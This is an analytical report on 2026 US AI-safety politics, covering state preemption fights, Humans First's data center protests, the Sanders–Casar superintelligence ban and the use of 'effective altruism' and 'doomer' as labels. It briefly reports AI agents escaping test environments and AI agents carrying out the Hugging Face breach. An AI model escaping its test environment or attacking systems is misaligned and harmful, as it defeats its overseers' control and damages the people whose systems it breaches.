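A president cannot repeal a state law, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued at each step that the administration has no power to override one. By late November 2026, the administration had produced a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement but no statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal pressure may still have had some effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in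 May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. Butler's group said the new version removed important safety and testing requirements. But Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked for a veto.

### Humans First and the data center protests

Since the Senate vote, campaigners have tried to build lasting organizations on this shared suspicion. The most active has been the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. The signers included Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. In March 2026 the institute published 33 "pro-human" principles, including that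 people must stay in charge of AI and that companies should answer for its effects.

Humans First also began as a bipartisan project. Its first employees included staff of the Center for AI Safety, which also lent it start-up money, according to Fox News and NBC reports cited in Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026). In April 2026 it chose a new chair, Amy Kremer, a longtime organizer in the Tea Party, the conservative movement against taxes and federal power that began in 2009. Humans First would now work only with conservatives, and its progressive staff would set up their own group. The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to Humans First, took this as proof that the group had always been a front for left-wing donors.

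A more ordinary explanation is that Kremer's audience may not trust a group that also employs progressives, so two groups would persuade more people than one. But that is also a sign of sorting, because people who began with a cross-party organization decided after a few months that they would do better with one for each side.

Kremer's main cause is data centers, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI. Humans First planned protests in at least 125 places for July 18, 2026, according to *US data center protests go national as backlash grows*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Texas had the most, with 16, followed by Georgia with 11 and California, Florida and Pennsylvania with seven each. Fox News found small crowds in its footage of five protests, and in Gilroy, California, some protesters carried signs against the immigration agency ICE. The Illinois Green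 Party helped organize another protest near Chicago.

Conservative critics used all of this against Humans First. Its spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that Trump's movement had also grown by converting people. A source told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence at the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*).

In the autumn, a Humans First bus covered more than 8,000 miles in five weeks and stopped outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The group's 13-point charter included local control over where data centers go and opposition to unconstitutional surveillance. One of its advisers said the group was not against AI and wanted the communities that host data centers to benefit from them.

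Anger at data centers crosses party lines. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction, and 14% would support a data center for AI in their own community. Relying on another outlet's count, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that around 45 local measures on data centers were on ballots in November, and about 33 restrictive ones passed.

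Conservative populists and progressives agree less about what to do. In March 2026 Sen. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a national moratorium on new data centers. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, presents the moratorium as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, later ordered a one-year moratorium in her state. Kremer accuses Republicans of giving technology companies a "free pass", but she opposes moratoriums like New York's. She wants decisions made openly, well-paid union jobs and a way to punish developers who break their promises.

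Opposition to data centers is also a poor substitute for support for AI safety. Most opponents complain about electricity bills, water and noise, which politicians can address without regulating AI itself. House leaders scheduled a bill in September to protect households from rising power costs, while Speaker Mike Johnson rejected emergency legislation on AI. Concern about AI's environmental effects may also be dividing along party lines. A poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago found that 53% of Americans were very or extremely concerned about these effects, up from 41% a year earlier, with Democrats accounting for much of the rise.

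### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

The Future of Life Institute brought conservative populists and progressives together at its Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on September 15, 2026. Nearly 300 people came, including religious leaders, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reported beforehand that organizers had also lined up Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

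Sanders spoke about AI that escapes human control and announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Bannon, speaking next, called AI the defining issue of the time. He said "We're not doomers", a usually hostile term for people who think AI may well destroy humanity, but he would not give AI companies "carte blanche". According to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), the two showed little sign of agreement on how to regulate AI.

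The table sets out what each side wants.

| Issue | Conservative populists | Progressives |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Fear mass layoffs, but have few concrete proposals | Fear mass layoffs and want a public fund that owns a share of AI companies |
| Children | Limit minors' access to chatbots | Let states protect children; warn of emotional dependence on chatbots |
| Local control | States keep their AI laws; towns have a say over data centers | States keep their AI laws; pause new data centers nationwide |
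| Corporate power | Make companies pay for harm; keep decisions local | Create a federal department with power over the companies |
| Extinction risk | Some take it seriously, but few lead with it | Leading figures make it a main argument |
| China | Cut off chips, technology and researchers | Negotiate a joint pause |

The two sides agree most on protecting children. In late 2025, Sanders warned in a CNN interview of a future in which people get emotional support from machines. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, made a similar case on the same program that day. She was cosponsoring a bill to protect minors from chatbots, according to Reader Supported News' *Bernie Sanders Criticizes AI as 'the Most Consequential Technology in Humanity'*. Both sides can support such a bill without resolving their differences on the other issues in the table.

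Conservative populists and progressives both fear that AI will take jobs, but they share little else on the issue. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* reports that many conservative skeptics see AI as a repeat of the factory closures of the 1980s to 2000s, but that their labor proposals are vague because the subject is awkward for a Republican. Sanders, by contrast, has proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to pay for a public fund. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes the plan as half public ownership and a $1,000 dividend for every American. Republicans who supported it would have to defend something close to partial nationalization, although The American Conservative notes that some conservative skeptics favor government stakes in AI companies.

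Both sides think the companies are too powerful, and they say so in similar terms. Bannon speaks of "technofeudalism" and Sanders of "Big Tech oligarchs". But Kremer objects that these companies "deplatformed President Trump and silenced covid dissent". Someone who remembers the companies as censors may not want a federal department to have power over what AI systems can do, because a future administration could use that power for censorship again.

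Conservative populists and progressives disagree most about China. Bannon wants to stop exchanging chips, technology and knowledge with it, and told the assembly, "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China." Sanders said on the same stage that he hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would agree to pause advanced AI. He has compared such an agreement to Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The two approaches are not strictly contradictory, since Reagan also restricted exports to the Soviet Union while he negotiated with it. But they lead to different votes, and a Republican who campaigns on expelling Chinese researchers is unlikely to want an agreement that depends on Chinese inspectors or promises.

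### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the bill Sanders promised, is the clearest test of how far the alliance extends. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on September 23, 2026. According to thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Casar had come to believe that AI could cause human extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

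*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released in early September, defined superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people "across a broad range" of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The version they introduced is a little narrower, since AI must now surpass people in most fields to meet the first part of the definition. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Read strictly, a ban on systems that can deceive people could cover some that companies already sell.

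The bill would also pause advanced AI, which the House version defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules. After that, developers would submit plans before starting work and need approval before release. People who recklessly broke some provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty".

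S. 2938, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, is much milder, with a threshold ten times higher and no pause. The fictional Larkfield AI could release its model under that bill, but could not have started training it during the Sanders–Casar pause. Its smaller competitor, which S. 2938 would not cover, would also have to stop. The president would influence how long the pause lasted, because filling a new department's senior posts depends on the White House.

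Reports of the bill list as sponsors Casar, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, and Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, but no Republicans. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, has argued in the conservative *Washington Examiner* for an enforceable deal with China. He credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously, but said that "a more measured approach is necessary" and did not endorse the ban. A few current employees of AI companies did endorse it. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

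The pause and the treaty are harder for conservative populists to accept than a new agency or the ban, because both raise the question of China. Johnson said that Congress "cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us", and Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. A new agency probably does not deter conservative populists, or at least not all of them, since Hawley proposed one with Blumenthal in 2023. The ban may not be an obstacle either, since Bannon signed the 2025 statement, although that statement would let scientists and the public lift the prohibition later and Sanders wants it to be permanent.

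The bill is also becoming associated with Democrats. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the sponsors said it should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress. The day after the midterms, Ansari called for a pause and a ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda". *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren had already backed a pause the day after the Pro-Human Assembly. Support for a pause is spreading, but mostly among Democrats, which makes it easier for a Republican to treat it as the other party's idea.

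### Conservatives who want AI faster

Conservative populists are a minority among Republican officials. The American Conservative divides the right into three camps, with the skeptics at one end and the "techno-optimists" at the other. The optimists include Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen and Dean Ball, who has joined OpenAI since criticizing S. 2938. They are the smallest camp but have the most money and the best access to the White House, even though Sacks is no longer AI czar. The largest camp, which includes most elected Republicans, generally favors business and has no strong views on AI.

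The optimists expect AI to bring new cures, cheap energy and fast economic growth, so they think every delay means lost lives and income. They also think the United States could lose a race with China by hesitating. They argue that fifty sets of state rules would slow American companies for little benefit. The worry about many different rules has some basis, since state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035 is weaker, because it rests on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

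The alliance has the most trouble answering the argument that Chinese developers could catch up if the United States paused alone, an objection that Casar acknowledges people in the industry have raised. Sanders's reply depends on a treaty that doesn't exist. But the optimists' position isn't consistent either. Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers, while the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, which are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it. Anyone who believes that the race with China will decide the century should find these sales hard to justify. Bannon is closer than Sacks to the think tanks' hawks on chip sales.

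The American Conservative argues that the middle camp usually sides with the optimists but will make minor concessions, such as asking data centers to pay more for power. It predicts that public opinion will help the skeptics over time, while inertia will help the optimists.

### What the alliance can block and what it can pass

Conservative populists mattered in July 2025 because Democrats could not filibuster a budget bill. Republicans held 53 seats, so Democrats needed four Republican votes to strike the ban. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored the amendment, and enough other Republicans were evidently likely to join them that Cruz gave up. From January 2027 Democrats will hold 56 seats, enough to block a preemption bill without Republican votes. To pass a bill of their own, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster and eleven to override a veto.

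Neither wing has much power over an executive order, because Congress would have to pass a law to repeal it and Trump would veto that law. The states and the courts are better placed to resist the order, and the legal arguments against it do not depend on whether Kremer and Sanders agree.

Some bills could attract enough Republicans to pass. Trump's order already exempts child safety laws from the preemption he wants, so he would find it awkward to veto a bill on chatbots and minors. He has also pressed data center operators to help with households' energy costs. Casar hopes to work with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, and Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills against the misuse of personal data. Most of these bills would not regulate the training of frontier models.

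The overlap is smaller on catastrophic risk. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reported that in September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to move faster on pending AI oversight bills after AI agents had escaped from test environments. Hawley and Blackburn already support compulsory testing. Sanders plans to reintroduce his whole bill in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If he offered the ban on superintelligence without the pause and the new department, Republicans who admire Bannon would have to decide whether they agree with the statement Bannon signed.

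## How AI safety was tied to effective altruism and "doomers"

Opponents now call people who warn about catastrophic AI risk "doomers" or "effective altruists." The first label implies that they are pessimists by temperament and can be ignored, and the second that they belong to an organized movement with rich patrons. Steve Bannon distanced himself from the first label when he told the Pro-Human Assembly that he and his allies were not doomers.

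Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, it spread in the 2010s through universities and online communities, and its members first worked on causes such as malaria prevention and farm animal welfare. Some later took up "longtermism", the view that protecting future generations should be a top priority, which led them to work on pandemics, nuclear war and AI.

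Opponents turn "effective altruism" into a label in four steps. They start with a link that anyone can document, such as a grant or a former employer. They then claim that the people with these links are secretly working together. Next, they extend the movement's bad reputation to the policies those people support. Finally, officials repeat the phrase until they no longer need to explain it.

A documented link to effective altruism can fall well short of showing coordination. Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government and gets much of its money from an effective altruist donor. In August 2025 Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favor limits on chip sales to China.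 The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported these facts and asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, but the office did not answer. Banks is also a longtime critic of China and had reason to want such a bill without a fellow's influence.

### Who pays for AI policy work

Most of the money at issue comes from one couple, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation Good Ventures and through Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The table lists four of the largest or most disputed grants. The figures come from Scribner; Good Ventures' own record, *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022); and two Washington Examiner investigations, the second of which is *Documents show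 how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $30 million (reported) | 2017 | Scribner |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank | $97 million | 2019–2021 | Washington Examiner |
| Technology policy fellowship | $2,869,940 | 2022 | Good Ventures |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $11.8 million | 2023 | Washington Examiner |

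The fellowship grant paid for training, mentoring and full-time placements in AI or biosecurity policy, and some of it went to the fellows' host organizations. Horizon then took over the program. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, as well as others in the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows. Horizon told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that someone had compared its work to a dating app for technical experts and government managers who would not otherwise meet.

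Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and lets hosts direct fellows' work. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest.

Most of this funding and staffing is not secret. Good Ventures publishes the amounts and purposes of its grants, and Horizon publishes profiles of some fellows. But Horizon received millions of dollars more through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy donors, and readers can't tell from the foundation's name whose money it was. Federal agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, and they don't have to report those assignments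 to the government's personnel office.

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, and this is awkward for the movement. Around the same time, Jason Matheny, who had founded CSET, joined the Biden White House. He brought in Benjamin Buchanan, also from CSET, who later helped design the limits on chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, and Buchanan says he answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff.

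In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He could no longer profit from it personally, but a charity that holds the shares would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

### From Politico's reporting to Ted Cruz's letters

Effective altruism had a good reputation in Silicon Valley until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest donors and its best-known public face. He was on trial for fraud in October 2023 when Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon about what it called a "billionaire-backed network" of AI advisers in Washington. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding, through Horizon, more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, agencies and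 think tanks. Fortune (2023), summarizing the article that week, said Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence".

In 2023, critics mainly complained that the network would lead to too little regulation. They feared that talk of long-term risks would distract Congress from the harm companies were already doing, and that advisers with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic would go easy on those companies. TYT (2023), a progressive talk show, covered the story at once and praised the reporting. So did the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, which called the funder a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organization.

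Ted Cruz then used the same reporting to make nearly the opposite complaint. In a July 1, 2024 letter to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published, he attacked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI for doing too much. He noted that agencies had finished all the tasks due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people into AI roles, and asked who had done the work. He suggested that it was staff on loan from outside groups, and cited Bordelon's article for the "reasonable concerns" this raised. Cruz also cited a March 2024 New York Post article with the headline claim that effective altruists were "secretly placing followers" in the White House.

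In the letter, Cruz calls Moskovitz "a leader of the 'Effective Altruism' movement" and says he was paying fellows at the National Security Council and two departments. Cruz also cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had funded jobs in the White House science office. He concludes that "large AI technology companies" were shaping policy from the inside to keep out competitors. But Schmidt had left Google and Moskovitz had left Facebook, so the letter does not show that any company directed either man's giving. Cruz didn't mention Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic, which would have strengthened his case. He did note that the head of the government's AI Safety Institute had worked at OpenAI.

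Cruz sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. Technology executives had already helped to fund dozens of science jobs in the Biden administration, according to Axios' *Ted Cruz probes tech money funding Biden AI staff* (2024).

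Cruz changed targets in September 2024, when he asked Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, to explain its part in drafting the order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). On November 21 he asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit, for failing to register as a foreign agent, according to Capeloto's *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024). His request, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), concerns the center's lobbying, its work with the British government's AI Safety Institute and its staff in Britain.

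Cruz also wrote that the center "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy", citing as evidence that it lists unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. By that standard, Josh Hawley's years of warnings about layoffs would also count as left-wing. Within a paragraph, Cruz went from suspecting the center of being a foreign agent to treating it as part of the left, which shows how quickly the accusation moved from particular donors to AI safety itself.

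### Critics on the left and the fight over SB 1047

Others made this criticism before Republicans did. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, a leading critic of bias in AI, wrote in Wired in November 2022 that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. She and the philosopher Émile Torres later argued that the movement belongs to a family of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Critics like them think that talk of future catastrophe takes money and attention from people AI already harms, such as victims of biased software and badly paid data workers. They share David Sacks's view that rich donors have distorted the debate, though they want more regulation of AI companies and he wants less.

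The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 also divided the left. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut the models down, and the state attorney general could have sued over catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. Opponents in the technology industry used that connection to present it as an effective altruist project.

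The state Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, but leading Democrats in Congress opposed it. Nancy Pelosi called it well-intentioned but ill-informed. Zoe Lofgren, from Silicon Valley, objected that it dealt with hypothetical catastrophes and neglected proven harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren and Ro Khanna, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on September 29. He said the bill covered only the largest models and might give the public a false sense of security.

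None of these Democrats needed the label to make their case, although Lofgren's argument was close to that of the AI ethics critics. The companies' positions did not follow party lines either. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, Anthropic said after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who was then campaigning for Trump, supported it. Khanna opposed the bill in 2024, but his current proposals are much stricter than anything in it.

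A Democrat did use the label openly in November 2025. Josh Vlasto, a former adviser to the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, was the spokesman for Leading the Future, an AI industry super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates). Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress who had written a state law on frontier AI. Vlasto told Weigel that Bores was acting as a tool of the effective altruism movement. "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman," Bores replied. Vlasto was speaking for the industry group, not his party, but he evidently thought the label might work on Democratic primary voters.

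### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 the White House directed the accusation at Anthropic. Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, had published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he said he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). 404 Media reported that Clark compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He wanted companies to say openly what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

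Sacks replied on X on October 14 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening the public to get rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

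Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejected the accusations and stressed how closely his views matched JD Vance's (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Amodei said that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also defended Anthropic's support for SB 53, the narrower law that California had passed in September 2025 in place of SB 1047. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

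That threshold is a good answer to the claim about startups. SB 1047 also counts against Sacks's theory, because three of the largest developers fought the bill, and they should have welcomed it if he were right. But Anthropic could still gain from rules it helped write, especially if it already follows most of them and its competitors do not. thezvi also argues that companies using fear as marketing would not discourage their staff from talking about extinction, or lose employees who resign to speak out. This is decent evidence against a coordinated campaign, but a company might welcome a measured warning from its chief executive and still not want an alarming one from a junior researcher.

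Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, was one of Anthropic's most prominent defenders, which probably did not help the company. People who already suspected it of siding with Democrats could take his support as confirmation.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Three weeks later Sacks extended the charge from one company to the whole movement. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", relying on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict rules or a halt. According to the summary of her findings in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Weiss-Blatt traces most of the money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She estimates that together they have given more than $1 billion. Open Philanthropy is by far the largest donor.

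The billion dollars covers work "to study or mitigate" existential risk, so it includes technical research as well as advocacy. A map of groups that share donors and vocabulary also does not show that they coordinate. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Sacks's account also relies heavily on Bankman-Fried's name, although his exchange had been bankrupt for three years and could hardly have been financing a campaign in 2025.

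As evidence that the money had changed public opinion, Sacks cited a survey in which 83% of people in China thought that AI did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 gives the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Americans are therefore about as wary as people in some other rich countries, which suggests that donations to American think tanks are not the main explanation. Adelstein similarly argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, whereas the donors worry about extinction.

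The label reached its largest audience in September 2026. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the administration responded within days. The Defense Department, which had clashed with Anthropic earlier that year, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The Blaze's *‘Don’t be evil’ may be dead, but ‘don’t be Frankenstein’ is alive* (2026) credits the slogan to Trump himself, over a stern picture of him, while Scribner attributes it to the department. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

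Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company with large defense contracts, said that effective altruism was the dominant culture of the AI laboratories and called it "a doomsday cult", according to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026). He objected that its members had been predicting the end of humanity since the early 2000s, before any significant AI existed. Those early predictions could not have been based on today's systems, but that doesn't mean they were wrong.

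His description fits some companies better than others. Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have not called themselves effective altruists.

By this point the "doomer" label covered people with opposing aims for AI. Sankar says effective altruists are obsessed with building a "machine god", but campaigners who want to ban superintelligence are also called doomers. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* divides doomers into a "hardcore" camp of effective altruists and a corporate one around Anthropic, and says that both want control. It also concedes that most doomers are "genuinely sincere", though the newsletter's earlier article, *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, had accused them of "quietly advancing a hyper political project".

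The word "doomer" also separates the risks conservatives may take seriously from those they should laugh at. The Townhall column accepts fraud, deepfakes and cyberattacks as real dangers that existing law can handle, and dismisses the rest as science fiction. The Hugging Face breach two months earlier fits neither category, because the hackers were AI agents.

### What is true in the charge

Sacks and Cruz are right that the funding is unusually concentrated. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife paid for nearly all of CSET's early work and much of Horizon's, and the same people turn up repeatedly at CSET, RAND, Horizon and the Biden White House. A movement that relied on one donor would share that donor's blind spots, and groups that depended on Moskovitz might hesitate to criticize Anthropic, in which he had invested. His stake was a real conflict of interest, and critics were right to publicize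 it.

The funding does not show that donors dictated anyone's views. The Washington Examiner, whose reporting is the best evidence for that charge, notes that donors often support people who already agree with them. The grants are also not evidence about whether AI is safe, because Open Philanthropy would have had a reason to fund work on the risk whether or not it had judged the danger correctly. The same argument would apply to people who say the risk is exaggerated, since they include investors in AI companies and executives who sell AI to the government. To judge the risk, people have to look at what AI systems do in tests and in incidents such as the breach.

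### Republicans and religious conservatives who share the worry

The label is hardest to apply to conservatives who came to AI safety for their own reasons. Brendan Steinhauser, whose Alliance for Secure AI declined to back the Sanders–Casar ban, helped build the Tea Party and ran a Senate campaign for John Cornyn of Texas. His wife, Randan, worked under Betsy DeVos, Trump's first education secretary. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, an interview with Liron Shapira, they describe recruiting parents and religious leaders, and Brendan says that Trump's voters support safeguards. Shapira, who recently announced that he is a Republican, uses the doomer label jokingly himself, calling his show *Doom Debates* and asking guests for their "P(Doom)", the probability they put on catastrophe.

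Religious conservatives have a separate source of concern about AI, one that doesn't require any interest in longtermism. The American Conservative reported that many were receptive to *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. Brad Littlejohn of the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group, told the magazine that AI was a runaway train, already harming children, workers and communities.

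Religious arguments can also make the label more damaging. Sankar has said that secular people in Silicon Valley are "filling the God-shaped hole" in their hearts with artificial general intelligence. The Blaze accuses doomers of wanting to create an evil god so they can save the world from it. A Christian who hears effective altruism described as a rival faith has a reason to reject it, and may also reject the policies it supports.

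Conservative groups also have some links to effective altruism. In May 2026 the Washington Examiner ran the headline "From effective altruists to MAGA" over an article on the origins of Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety helped start. The Future of Life Institute, which hosted Bannon on stage, received part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, as Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported in 2023. Critics can therefore trace almost any conservative group that works with the older safety organizations to the same donors, though this does not show why its members joined.

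Some conservatives have rejected the label. In September 2026, *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* in The American Conservative called effective altruism the White House's "internal boogeyman". The article grants that there are good reasons to question a company preparing to go public, but calls it reckless to dismiss the warnings.

### Whether the label changes minds

There is little evidence that the effective altruism label works directly on voters, mostly because nobody seems to have looked. Voters would have to know what effective altruism is, and few did before the 2026 campaign. In 2022, before FTX collapsed, the research group Rethink Priorities, which has ties to the movement, estimated that about 7% of American adults had heard of it, and under 3% on a stricter test of whether they knew what it was. Those numbers have presumably risen with the attention since then, but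 Axios still thought in September 2026 that its readers needed an explanation. "Doomer" needs less explaining, so it may be the more effective insult.

Polls taken around the administration's campaign show no collapse in support for AI safety. The Democratic pollster David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and that large majorities in both parties wanted immediate government action even after reading about the risk from China. But Shor did not test the effect of the label, and a few days is too short for voters to pick up a new cue from their party.

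No published experiment appears to have measured how the effective altruist label affects support for a policy. Researchers could easily run one by describing the same testing bill to everyone, then telling one randomly chosen group that effective altruists support it, another that a conservative family group does, and a third nothing about its supporters. They would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group to reliably detect a five-point drop in Republican support. A fourth group could be told that "AI doomers" support the bill, to test whether the two labels have different effects.

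The label may matter more to officials, their staff and donors, who know what it means and have to decide whom to hire and meet. A Republican office might now hesitate to take a Horizon fellow, though no one has reported a drop in placements. Even people who use the label seem willing to consider AI safety legislation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz blamed "Big Tech and the Radical Left" for the push to regulate AI. By September 2026 he was in talks with Amy Klobuchar on a catastrophic-risk bill.

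## How AI safety was tied to censorship and "woke AI"

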